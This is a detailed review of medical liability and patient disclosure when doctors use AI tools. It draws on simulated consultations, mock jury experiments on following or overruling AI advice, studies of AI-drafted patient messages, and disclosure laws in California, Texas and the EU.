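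American doctors have similar expectations. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 physicians about a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs and doses. One said "it's my license that's on the line, not the AI's". Doctors disagree more about who should be liable. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of earlier research, found them divided over whether it should be physicians or developers, but only four of the studies it covered examined liability.

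After 53 of the consultations, the actors said who would be responsible if they came to harm, and they could name more than one party. Between 60% and 91% named the clinician, depending on the design. Lawton and colleagues report that the patient was named second most often and the AI least often in every design. In their chart, however, the AI seems to have been named more often than the patient (38% to 23%) when it supplied both a recommendation and information.

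Actors blamed the patient surprisingly readily, often for following a doctor's advice. In the same chart, 40% held the patient responsible after the AI interview, the same proportion as in the information-only design. These results show no sign that talking to an AI exposes patients to more blame. With about ten consultations in each design, though, the study could have missed quite a large effect.

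The white paper gives the number of outside reviewers as 28 in one place and 27 in another. The results must come from 27 reviewers, because each received three transcripts and there were 81 reviews. In the text, 45% of those who answered (30 of 67) would hold the clinician responsible for any harm, but the chart shows 28%. The other answers in the chart add up to 54%, so the total is close to 100% only if the 45% figure is used. About a quarter chose "other", which included blaming the hospital trust and waiting for an investigation.

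A more serious discrepancy concerns the quality of the consultations. Lawton and colleagues write that only 10% fell below expectations. Their chart divides the ratings into five groups (4%, 28%, 28%, 30% and 10%). Two of these groups are below expectations, but no two of the percentages add up to 10%. If the percentages follow the order of the chart's labels, 10% of consultations fell far below expectations and another 30% fell below them in some respects.

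The higher figure fits better with another result. The reviewers agreed with the outcome in only 73% of cases, but in 81% they thought clinical colleagues would agree with it. Some reviewers evidently disagreed with a decision but could imagine respectable doctors supporting it, and the Bolam test depends on that distinction.

The white paper does not break these judgements down by design. Only 6% of the reviews, about five, concerned consultations without AI, which is too few to serve as a baseline. The study was meant to find out how a body of doctors would regard decisions made with AI, but without these comparisons it can't show whether any design made those decisions easier or harder to defend.

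### What the doctors told the patient

In 41 of the 53 consultations, the doctor did not tell the patient about the AI. Lawton and colleagues describe disclosure as higher in diabetes (28 of 35) than in obstetrics (13 of 18), but these add up to 41, so they are the consultations without disclosure. Disclosure was actually a little higher in obstetrics (5 of 18) than in diabetes (7 of 35).

The total of 53 also seems to include nine consultations without AI. Doctors told the patient about the AI in 12 of the other 44, or about 27%.

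Some doctors didn't mention the AI because its output had made no difference to them, others because they thought "the computer says this" was not good medical care. Disclosure was most common in the information-only design, where a doctor could turn the screen round and point to a number. An American physician interviewed by Mansi and colleagues gave another reason for not mentioning the AI, saying it might "advertise [that] I'm no better than the computer I sit in front of".

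Most of the actors did not mind not being told about the AI. One was content for the doctor to use any tool, since the result "becomes their advice". Another wondered what else the doctor had left out, and a few wanted to be told about the AI for major decisions, such as how to give birth. But the actors did not have to start insulin or have an operation, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a patient would feel on learning about the AI after an injury.

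The obstetric doctor who saw the woman with the scar did not intend to tell her that the AI had suggested a vaginal birth. The doctor thought the suggestion was wrong, and in the study's script it was. Hearing it would probably have frightened her for no benefit. But a doctor who mistakenly rejects a correct suggestion has the same reason to keep quiet. The patient then loses the chance to ask why the doctor and the AI disagree, and nobody else in the room is likely to ask.

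### Algorithmic deference

Lawton and colleagues saw signs of algorithmic deference in the interviews, meaning that doctors felt pressure to follow the AI against their own judgement. Suppose the AI recommends insulin, which is a reasonable choice, but the doctor believes tablets would be better for seven in ten such patients. If the doctor prescribes tablets and the patient is harmed, a barrister will see the AI's recommendation in the record and ask why the doctor ignored it. That question won't come up if the doctor prescribes insulin. Deferring may therefore feel safer every time, even though the doctor believes it is the wrong choice for seven in ten of these patients.

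Lawton and colleagues expect most disagreements to involve advice that is defensible but not the best, which a doctor has less reason to challenge than an obvious mistake. The extra work of overriding an AI can also discourage doctors from doing so. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan that an AI has marked as highly suspicious. Accepting the output could lead to needless treatment, but to override it the specialist has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy.

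The theory holds only if doctors believe that following the AI will protect them. It isn't clear that the participants in Shared CAIRE believed this, since they expected to be liable whatever they did. Medical Protection, in a statement quoted in Mondaq's *doctors bots and the buck*, also sees legal danger in both following and overruling an AI. If both were equally dangerous, a doctor would gain no legal protection by deferring. Whether deferring protects doctors therefore depends on whether courts and juries are harder on those who overrule an AI, which experiments such as *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* have tested directly.

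Doctors often expressed doubt in the interviews. The obstetric doctor who received bad advice about the woman with the scar wondered, "am I barking up the wrong tree?" A diabetes doctor given the wrong advice for the pregnant patient worried about having missed something. In the Turing Institute's survey, 54% of doctors were confident that they would ignore a recommendation they disagreed with, and Lawton and colleagues contrast this confidence with the confusion they observed. But doctors can second-guess a decision and still make it, and no doctor in the published quotations admits to following the AI against their own judgement to avoid blame.

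The closest example comes from a diabetes doctor who felt "slightly under pressure" to start insulin and would otherwise have continued with changes to diet and lifestyle. Lawton and colleagues offer this as an example of deference. However, the patient was the lorry driver, and the researchers had written the AI's advice in his case to agree with clinical guidance, so the pressure was towards the answer that the study treated as correct.

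Another doctor disagreed with the advice for the lorry driver and lost confidence in the consultation. A third complained that the AI had given a black and white answer about the driver when the question was "not that simple", although the researchers had designed his case to have a clear next step. The doctors may have had good reasons for their discomfort, since guidance does not settle what an individual patient should do, but the discomfort is not evidence that the AI was misleading them.

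*The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, 2026) argues that an accurate algorithm is useless if it never changes a mistaken doctor's mind, so some pressure on doctors is necessary. Whether that pressure does harm depends on how often the AI is right when it and the doctor disagree, and on whether doctors defer to it more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

Shared CAIRE could have given at least a rough answer to the last part, because the researchers knew in advance which advice was wrong and could have counted how many doctors followed it under each design. The white paper does not include that count, so the study does not show how often doctors deferred, although it does document how disagreement feels.

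### The seven recommendations

Lawton and colleagues draw seven recommendations from the study:

1. AI tools should give clinicians information, not recommendations about treatment, until product liability law has changed.
2. Governments should reform that law before hospitals deploy tools that recommend treatment.
3. AI companies should provide enough training and information for clinicians to feel comfortable accepting responsibility for using a tool.
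4. Clinicians should not treat an AI as a senior colleague, and official guidance should make clear that they need not defer to it.
5. Clinicians should decide, with the help of guidance, whether to tell a patient about an AI tool.
6. Developers should design tools together with the people who will use them.
7. Tools should give clinicians neither too much information nor too little.

The doctors' preferences and the German experiments on trust both support the opening recommendation. It is harder to say where information ends and a recommendation begins. The AI in the thyroid example recommends no treatment, but it is difficult to see "highly suspicious" and do nothing. Lawton and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn hospitals not to connect a diagnostic tool to a protocol that determines what happens next, because the tool would then in effect be recommending treatment.

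The study's data suggest that information can put pressure on doctors too. One of the strongest statements about disagreeing with the AI came from a doctor who felt guilty and exposed but still unconvinced. The paper attributes it to a consultation in the information-only design, which made no recommendation, so either the label is wrong or the figures alone unsettled the doctor. Another participant described becoming a "vessel" for passing on facts in two consultations, one of which used the information-only design.

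The case for reforming product liability rests on legal analysis, which simulated consultations cannot test. The people making it have a stake in the outcome and received funding from the Medical Protection Society's foundation. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at the Bradford hospitals, disclosed his interest in the 2024 article by calling himself "a potential liability sink". These interests don't make the legal analysis wrong, and the Law Commission has since reached a similar view of the 1987 Act, but a study funded by developers might have emphasised other results.

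However, hospitals don't have to wait for Parliament. The white paper advises them to consider buying a tool that recommends treatment only if product liability covers harmful recommendations or the developer's contract includes an indemnity or a way to share the loss. It also asks AI companies to commit to this publicly. This would address who pays for harm more directly than changing what appears on the screen.

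The interviews are persuasive about the need for training. Doctors wanted to know where the figures came from and whether anyone kept them up to date, and they could hardly evaluate an output without knowing this. Lawton and colleagues want companies to explain the tool's purpose, the settings in which they validated it, the limits of its training data and the thresholds behind its scores, and they want hospitals to set aside time for staff to learn this. Training also has a disadvantage for doctors, because those who have been taught a tool's weaknesses will find it harder to claim they didn't know about them.

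The American physicians had another worry, which this training would not address. They are used to warnings in their record systems that they must click to acknowledge, and they know that the click becomes part of the legal record. With the mock-up, they could not tell whether opening a recommendation, or ticking a box to report an error in it, would count against them in a lawsuit. Several therefore expected to avoid the feedback features, which are supposed to make the tool safer. A developer could remove some of this uncertainty by stating what the software records and who can see it.

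The advice not to treat an AI as a senior colleague addresses the doctors' doubts but leaves open what they should do instead. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma identify three approaches in the academic debate to disagreement between doctor and AI: working out when the doctor is justified in deferring, letting the doctor overrule the AI, and asking another human for an opinion. The third is closest to what doctors already do. One participant who was unsure about a case would have phoned a diabetes colleague if the tool had not been there. Asking a colleague takes up that person's time, but it also means that someone else knows the reasoning if the decision later goes wrong.

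Leaving disclosure to the doctor's discretion has the weakest support. The evidence comes largely from the habits of doctors who were using an unfamiliar tool for the first time, and from actors who had nothing at stake. Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to specify critical decisions for which clinicians must always tell the patient, and they accept that a doctor who rubber-stamps an AI's decision should disclose it. In other cases, doctors would still decide whether to tell patients about a disagreement that calls their own judgement into question.

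Few people would argue with designing tools alongside their users or providing the right amount of information. The study itself shows the value of involving users, since a developer who had watched two or three of these consultations would have shortened the transcripts. The doctors wanted sources, reasons and personalised risks, but they also wanted bullet points. Lawton and colleagues do not say how much information is enough, and the answer presumably differs between a trainee and a consultant.

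Overall, the recommendations favour an arrangement in which the patient talks only to the doctor. The study gives good reasons for this from the doctor's point of view, but it hardly tested what the patient might contribute. The actors saw a conversation that the researchers had written rather than talking to an AI themselves, and those in the AI interview design did not report being aware that an AI was involved. The study could not show whether the lorry driver would have told a machine about his licence when he would not have told a doctor, because the researchers had scripted his answers. Testing this requires software that actually interviews patients, such as Google's AMIE.

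## Mock jury studies: blaming doctors who follow or overrule AI

The doctors in Shared CAIRE expected to be liable for any harm, whether or not they had followed the AI. In mock jury studies, members of the public read about an invented lawsuit and decide who should win, or rate how reasonable the doctor was. These jurors, however, have generally been harder on doctors who overruled an AI that was right than on doctors who followed an AI that was wrong. This gives doctors a reason for algorithmic deference, though a weaker one than it first appears.

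Researchers use hypothetical lawsuits because there are hardly any real ones involving AI to study. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, had seen almost none by June 2026, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026).

### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

Bettelheim (2026) reported in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* on 23 November that mock jurors side with the patient more often when an AI has contradicted the radiologist. The finding comes from an experiment that Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025.

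Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In one case it was a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other it was lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. In one version, the radiologist worked without AI. In the other four, an AI had also examined the scan and either found the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

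In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Just over 56% of mock jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. Compared with the version without AI, the share siding with the patient was therefore about six percentage points lower when the AI missed the bleed and about 17 points higher when it found it. In the cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour.

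The extra blame may be fair, because a radiologist who has received a warning has a better chance of catching the bleed. But suppose an AI flags 100 scans and 80 of the flags are false alarms. A radiologist who looks carefully and dismisses most of them is doing the job well. Only a mistaken dismissal will lead to a lawsuit, however, and a juror who hears only about that one correct flag may wonder how anyone could have ignored the software.

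Error rates supply some of this missing information. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, telling participants how often the AI's all-clears were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect". A defence lawyer would therefore want the jury to hear the error rates, although the developer may be the only party that has them. The rates could also hurt the defence, because if only 2 of the 100 flags were false alarms, the radiologist would need a very good reason for dismissing one.

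In March 2026 Bernstein's team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* that reused the brain-bleed case. The patient had received a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke, which made the bleeding worse. According to the healthcare news outlet AJMC (2026), 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice.

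The second reading didn't find the bleed either, so the participants gave the radiologist credit for effort. That is close to the legal test for negligence, which depends on how careful the doctor was, not on whether the doctor was right. Bettelheim doubts whether doctors can find time for a second look.

### Doctors who reject advice about treatment

Before the first mock jury studies, legal scholars analyzed eight scenarios and concluded that doctors would face liability only if they departed from standard care, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. On this view, a doctor should ignore unusual advice from an AI.

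In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how American adults judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice, using an experiment run in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

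*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The average ratings are below, and higher numbers mean a more reasonable decision.

| What the doctor did | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
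|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give an unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give an unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In 2020, American mock jurors judged a doctor who followed an AI's advice to give five times the usual dose slightly more favorably than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. The legal scholars had expected the opposite. By 2023 the gap had almost disappeared. Despite its title, the later paper found that following the AI clearly helped the doctor only when the AI recommended standard care.

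All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. That doctor went against both normal practice and the AI, so the rating doesn't show how much of the disapproval was about overruling the AI. Among Americans, the difference in ratings between following and rejecting standard advice shrank from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies also recruited participants through different companies and worded the question differently.

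The German physicians are the best guide to what might happen in England. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case, and English judges also rely on expert evidence when they apply the Bolam test. The German physicians' average rating was above 5 for every decision, so they mostly agreed that other careful doctors could have done the same. They came from four academic hospitals and may be unlike the experts who appear in court, but their answers suggest that a doctor who overrules an AI for a sensible reason would find colleagues to defend the decision.

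### When overruling the AI is legally risky

The doctor's legal incentives depend on whether the AI is right, which the doctor doesn't know when deciding whether to follow it. The percentages in this table are from the brain-bleed case.

| | Doctor follows the AI | Doctor overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | The patient gets the right care and has little reason to sue | The patient may come to harm; 72.9% of mock jurors side with the patient |
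| **AI is wrong** | The patient may come to harm; 50% of mock jurors side with the patient | The patient gets the right care, and the doctor gets no legal credit for it |

Suppose both mistakes are equally likely to cause harm and a lawsuit, and the percentages are the doctor's chance of losing. If the doctor thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI is wrong, the risk from following it is *p* × 50%, and the risk from overruling it is (1 − *p*) × 72.9%. The two are equal when *p* = 72.9 ÷ (72.9 + 50), or about 59%.

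A doctor who is 55% sure that the AI is wrong should therefore overrule it for the patient's sake but would be legally safer following it. One who is 70% sure would be legally safer overruling it. Even if doctors who overruled a correct AI always lost in court, the threshold would rise only to 67%. If a second reading reduced the 72.9% to 53% and changed nothing else, the threshold would fall to about 51%. On these assumptions, fear of juries should affect only close decisions. It would not justify prescribing insulin, as the doctor in the earlier example does, despite believing that tablets are better for seven in ten such patients.

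The incentive is much stronger when following the AI has little downside for the doctor. If a radiologist acts on a false alarm, the patient usually has an unnecessary scan and rarely sues. If 95 of every 100 flags are false, dismissing them all would mean missing five bleeds, any of which could lead to a lawsuit that the radiologist would probably lose. Ordering 100 more scans would avoid that risk, but the burden would fall on the patients and whoever pays for the scans. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which Bettelheim says can increase spending and patients' anxiety.

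Overruling is therefore riskiest when an AI raises an alarm and the doctor does nothing, or when it recommends standard care and the doctor does something else. It is less risky when the AI's advice is unusual. Tobia and colleagues add that a doctor who is very confident that the advice would harm the patient should reject it regardless, because preventing the harm also avoids a lawsuit.

### From vignettes to verdicts

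Participants in these experiments read a short description online and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and deliberate together. If 73% of people favour the patient, a jury of twelve would start with about nine on the patient's side, who might well persuade the other three. Verdicts could therefore differ by more than the percentages suggest. Expert evidence might have the opposite effect if a good witness explained why the radiologist's reading was reasonable.

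The chemotherapy experiments also tested only one part of a negligence claim. Participants in the later experiment were told that the doctor's decision had definitely caused the harm, which a patient may struggle to prove in court. Tobia and colleagues note that most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. The likely verdict still influences the settlement, so the experiments may be relevant to these cases too.

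In the few real cases, the outcome can depend on details that the vignettes omit. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In England, NHS Resolution has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

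### The missing patient

None of these experiments varies what the patient knew or did. The radiologist never tells the patient that the software flagged a bleed, and the woman with cancer has no say in her dose. No published study seems to have tested whether jurors would judge a doctor less harshly for explaining the disagreement with the AI and letting the patient help decide. Schaffernak and colleagues' experiments on patients' trust don't answer this question, because the researchers deliberately left out whether the AI agreed with the doctor.

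The omission matters because the patient may be the reason the doctor disagrees with the AI. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* worried about their legal position when they disagreed with an AI. One described a tool that flags a patient as a suicide risk when a conversation with the patient may suggest otherwise. A jury might judge a psychiatrist who overruled the tool after talking with the patient for an hour differently from one who ignored it.

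The nearest evidence comes from cases without AI. *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?*, a systematic review, describes a study based on a real lawsuit about a blood test for prostate cancer. Three groups of mock jurors read notes that recorded no discussion of the test's pros and cons, and 83% of these jurors found the doctor negligent. One explained that if a discussion was not documented, it did not happen.

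Involving patients in decisions may also make them less likely to sue. *Beware of Reversal of an Anticoagulated Patient with Factor IX*, a case report with legal commentary, cites a simulation with 804 participants. Those whose imagined doctor had shared the decision were 80% less likely to say they would contact a lawyer. An AI warning could complicate this, because a patient who knew about it could later testify that the doctor knew too.

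Blame could also move to the patient. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents involving generative AI. None of the four scenarios was about a doctor, though one concerned a weight-loss plan. The jurors could blame the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it or the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again.

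One juror originally gave 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, this juror gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell, even though it had deployed the AI. In 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, at least some of its share went to the victim or the user. Everyone's share tends to rise when one party drops out, and after allowing for that, the figure was 27%.

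In a hospital, the doctor would normally be the user and the patient the victim, but a patient who consults a chatbot alone could be both. In some American states, a victim who bears half the fault receives no compensation. Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that divided the blame twice with the AI included both times, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds.

### Records of advice, disagreement and reasons

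In a lawsuit, both sides would want to know what the AI recommended and why the doctor disagreed. The American physicians interviewed by Mansi and colleagues already document the advice they get when they consult a colleague. One said that documenting a specialist's advice "makes me much more comfortable prescribing the medication". Almost all wanted to document an AI tool's recommendations too, even when they agreed with them.

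A second opinion does not always protect a doctor from liability. One of the physicians had testified in a case where a doctor consulted a colleague, departed from professional guidelines and was liable for the patient's injury. The physicians therefore wanted to see the relevant guidelines next to the AI's recommendation. They also thought it would help to document that they had explained the treatment to the patient.

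They were more cautious about the tool's feedback features. One would enter only text already in the medical notes, and another would report an error by emailing the medical director instead.

Mansi and colleagues don't propose a log of disagreements, but their interviews and the mock jury studies suggest what it should include:

- what the AI displayed, when it did so, and its known error rates
- the doctor's opinion before seeing the output, if the doctor had formed one
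- whether the doctor followed the AI, and why
- any guideline or colleague the doctor consulted
- what the doctor told the patient, and what the patient wanted.

Recording the doctor's initial opinion would help distinguish a doctor who agreed with the AI from one who gave in to it. It would also show whether a radiologist had looked at the scan twice, which made a large difference to mock jurors. *Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that doctors be able to justify accepting or rejecting advice on grounds other than that it came from the AI. A recorded reason such as "Looked again, the bright area is an old calcification" would be much easier to defend than a click on "dismiss".

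Doctors need to write down their reasons at the time. In the case described in *Beware of Reversal of an Anticoagulated Patient with Factor IX*, the senior doctor completed the notes three days after treating the patient and the intern seven days after. Juries may suspect that notes completed this late were written to avoid a lawsuit.

In the brain-bleed experiment, participants blamed the radiologist much less when they knew of no AI than when they knew that an AI had found the bleed. A doctor who has wrongly dismissed a warning therefore benefits if the record of it disappears, so hospitals should not let individual doctors decide which records the software keeps.

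But a complete log would also help careful doctors, because it would include the warnings they were right to dismiss. If a radiologist had overruled the AI 50 times in a year and been right 48 times, a jury considering one of the two mistakes could hear about the 48 correct decisions.

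## AI-drafted replies to patients and the duty to disclose AI use

A log of what an AI displayed is of little use to a patient who doesn't know one was used. Anyone who messages an American clinic online may be in this position, because AI may have drafted the reply sent under the doctor's name.

### From the patient's message to the doctor's reply

Nearly 90% of American health systems have a patient portal, a secure website or app where patients can see test results and write to their clinic. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that messaging rose by 157% during the COVID-19 pandemic and has stayed high since. Clinicians often have to work beyond their normal hours to answer the messages, so several large health systems now use a language model to write first drafts of the replies.

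Suppose a woman writes that her new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy. The record system passes her message to the model, and in some versions it also passes on the doctor's latest assessment. When the doctor opens the message, a draft reply appears below it, explaining that dizziness is common at first and advising the woman to drink plenty of water. The doctor can send the draft as it is, edit it, or write a different reply.

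The patient believes that her doctor wrote the advice to drink water. A cardiologist at another hospital has told her to limit fluids because of a weak heart, but this clinic's record doesn't mention it. If she knew that software had suggested the water, she might ask whether anyone had considered her heart. As it is, she may assume that her doctor already has. If she writes back, an AI may draft the next reply too.

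The arrangement is closer to the one-way design than it looks, because the patient supplies the question and reads the output but can't question an AI that she doesn't know about. The drafts can also fail to ask for information a doctor would probably want, such as whether she had fallen. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real conversations, which found that AI drafts frequently skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

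Patients can't reliably recognise these drafts from the writing. In one study that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 392 members of the public correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written a reply only about 65% of the time.

### Errors that doctors miss

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the results. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

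According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address the errors. If these ranges describe the four drafts, between seven and nine doctors sent each draft unedited, and at least four others changed the wording but left the mistake in. Edits to a message therefore do not prove that someone checked the facts.

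This was a small study with invented patients. A doctor who has known the woman with dizziness for ten years might remember her heart history without looking at the record. Clinicians in real clinics have also been more selective, using only 12% to 20% of drafts in the early pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed. In one pilot, clinicians sent 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. These figures suggest that fewer errors reach patients than the simulation might imply, but the pilots measured how often clinicians used the drafts, not how many errors they missed.

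Clinicians may also have ignored so many drafts because the drafts weren't very good. The pilots mostly used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Better models will presumably produce drafts that clinicians use more often and check less carefully. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use generative AI for documentation, found an average verification rate of 70%. Those who trusted the tools more checked less thoroughly, although those who had already seen errors checked more. Some may sensibly have concentrated their limited time on the passages most likely to be wrong.

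A missed error can be serious. In another study in the review, cancer doctors judged that about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented patient messages posed a risk of severe harm or death.

### California's exemption for reviewed messages

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 3030* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, along with clear instructions for contacting a human. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays on the screen throughout an online chat, and comes at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills don't need one.

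Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. If the doctor reads the advice about water and clicks send, the woman gets neither the disclaimer nor the instructions. The law doesn't specify how carefully the doctor must read or require a record of the review. The doctors in the simulation who sent faulty drafts would presumably have qualified for the exemption if they read them.

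Suppose two clinics each use AI to draft 1,000 replies a month, and 60 of the drafts at each clinic contain an error. The first clinic sends its drafts automatically with a disclaimer, so its patients receive 60 replies with errors. Doctors at the second clinic read every draft and, like those in the simulation, catch a third of the errors, so their patients receive 40 replies with errors, none of which carries a disclaimer.

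The second clinic is safer. This is the best argument for the exemption, which gives clinics a reason to have someone read the messages. But each of those 40 patients has less reason to question the mistake than a patient at the first clinic.

The exemption also affects who is held responsible for an error. The message carries only the doctor's name, so the woman will complain about the doctor. If she sues, she may not know to ask for the original AI draft. A doctor who has read and sent the message can hardly deny responsibility for it.

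Mia Bonta, the California legislator behind AB 1979, a 2026 law on AI in clinical decisions, has argued that having a human in the loop is "not a panacea". According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), which quotes this remark, the April version of the bill would have required clinics to ensure that a licensed professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving a decision based on an AI's output.

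The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), is weaker and requires clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise such judgement. A doctor arguably retains that ability even when sending 40 drafts in ten minutes without changing a word.

California's disclosure rule covers messages but not the advice they are based on. The Medical Board notes that the state's Medical Practice Act does not require doctors to tell patients about their use of AI. Under that Act, a doctor who follows an AI tool's recommendation to start insulin can explain the decision in person without mentioning the tool.

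### Texas and the European Union

Texas has two relevant disclosure laws, and neither has an exemption for AI output that a clinician has reviewed. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025, House Bill 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires providers who use AI "in relation to health care service or treatment" to disclose that use by the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

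The required disclosure tells patients that they are interacting with an AI system, but the woman with dizziness is interacting with a doctor who used one. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* describes the duty as applying when the patient "interacts with" an AI, which could exclude drafts that a doctor has reviewed. The law firm Reed Smith calls the statute's language "clunky".

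Even if the law covers reviewed drafts, patients may not notice the disclosure. It must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language, but the provider can supply it through a hyperlink, and one disclosure at the start of treatment appears to be enough. A patient who clicked past it in January may have forgotten it when she writes about her tablets in June. Patients cannot sue under the law; the state's attorney general enforces it and must give providers 60 days to correct a violation.

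The Texas Legislature also passed Senate Bill 1188, which requires practitioners who use AI for diagnostic purposes to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. The American Medical Association explains that diagnostic purposes include recommending a course of treatment, so the law may cover a draft that advises a patient to stop taking her tablets. California, by contrast, does not require disclosure when a practitioner has reviewed the draft.

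The EU's AI Act is closer to California's approach. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required developers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to services that mix AI and human replies. They exempt AI outputs that the recipient's main human contacts have "properly reviewed and sent". The Commission adds that companies should not use the mere possibility of human review to avoid the duty.

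"Properly reviewed" sounds stricter than "read and reviewed", and a court might decide that a three-second glance was not enough. But Article 50 places the duty on the developer, who has to design the system before knowing how carefully a particular doctor will read the drafts.

| Rule | AI reply that nobody reviewed | AI draft that a clinician reviewed | Who must ensure disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
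| California AB 3030 | Disclaimer and instructions for contacting a human | Neither | Clinic, hospital or doctor's office |
| Texas HB 149 | Disclosure by the first day of the service | Unclear; the same disclosure on a broad reading | Provider of the care |
| Texas SB 1188 | Disclosure if the AI has a diagnostic purpose | Disclosure if the AI has a diagnostic purpose | Practitioner |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure by the first interaction, unless obvious | None if the review was proper and a human sent the message | Developer |

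None of these rules requires the patient's consent. Under them, she may learn that AI was used, but she isn't entitled to insist that a human write the reply.

### How patients rate replies labelled as AI

Clinics may worry that patients will like a reply less if they know an AI wrote it. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, tested this in late 2023 with 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Participants read messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. Each reply was labelled as written by the doctor, labelled as written by AI, or left unlabelled. The researchers made some labels false to separate the effect of the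 label from that of the writing.

Participants rated AI-written replies 0.30 points higher than doctor-written ones on a five-point satisfaction scale, and the AI's replies made them feel more cared for. The AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.09 points compared with no label, and by 0.13 points compared with the doctor label. The researchers found no sign that the label's effect depended on who had actually written the reply or on whether the message concerned a possible cancer. An AI-written reply with the AI label should therefore still score about 0.2 points higher than a doctor's unlabelled reply.

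Disclosure therefore seems to have little downside, at least among volunteers who were not waiting for a real scan result. But doctors had checked the AI's replies for accuracy, so the study could not test the main potential benefit of disclosure, which is that patients who know about the AI might be more likely to notice a mistake.

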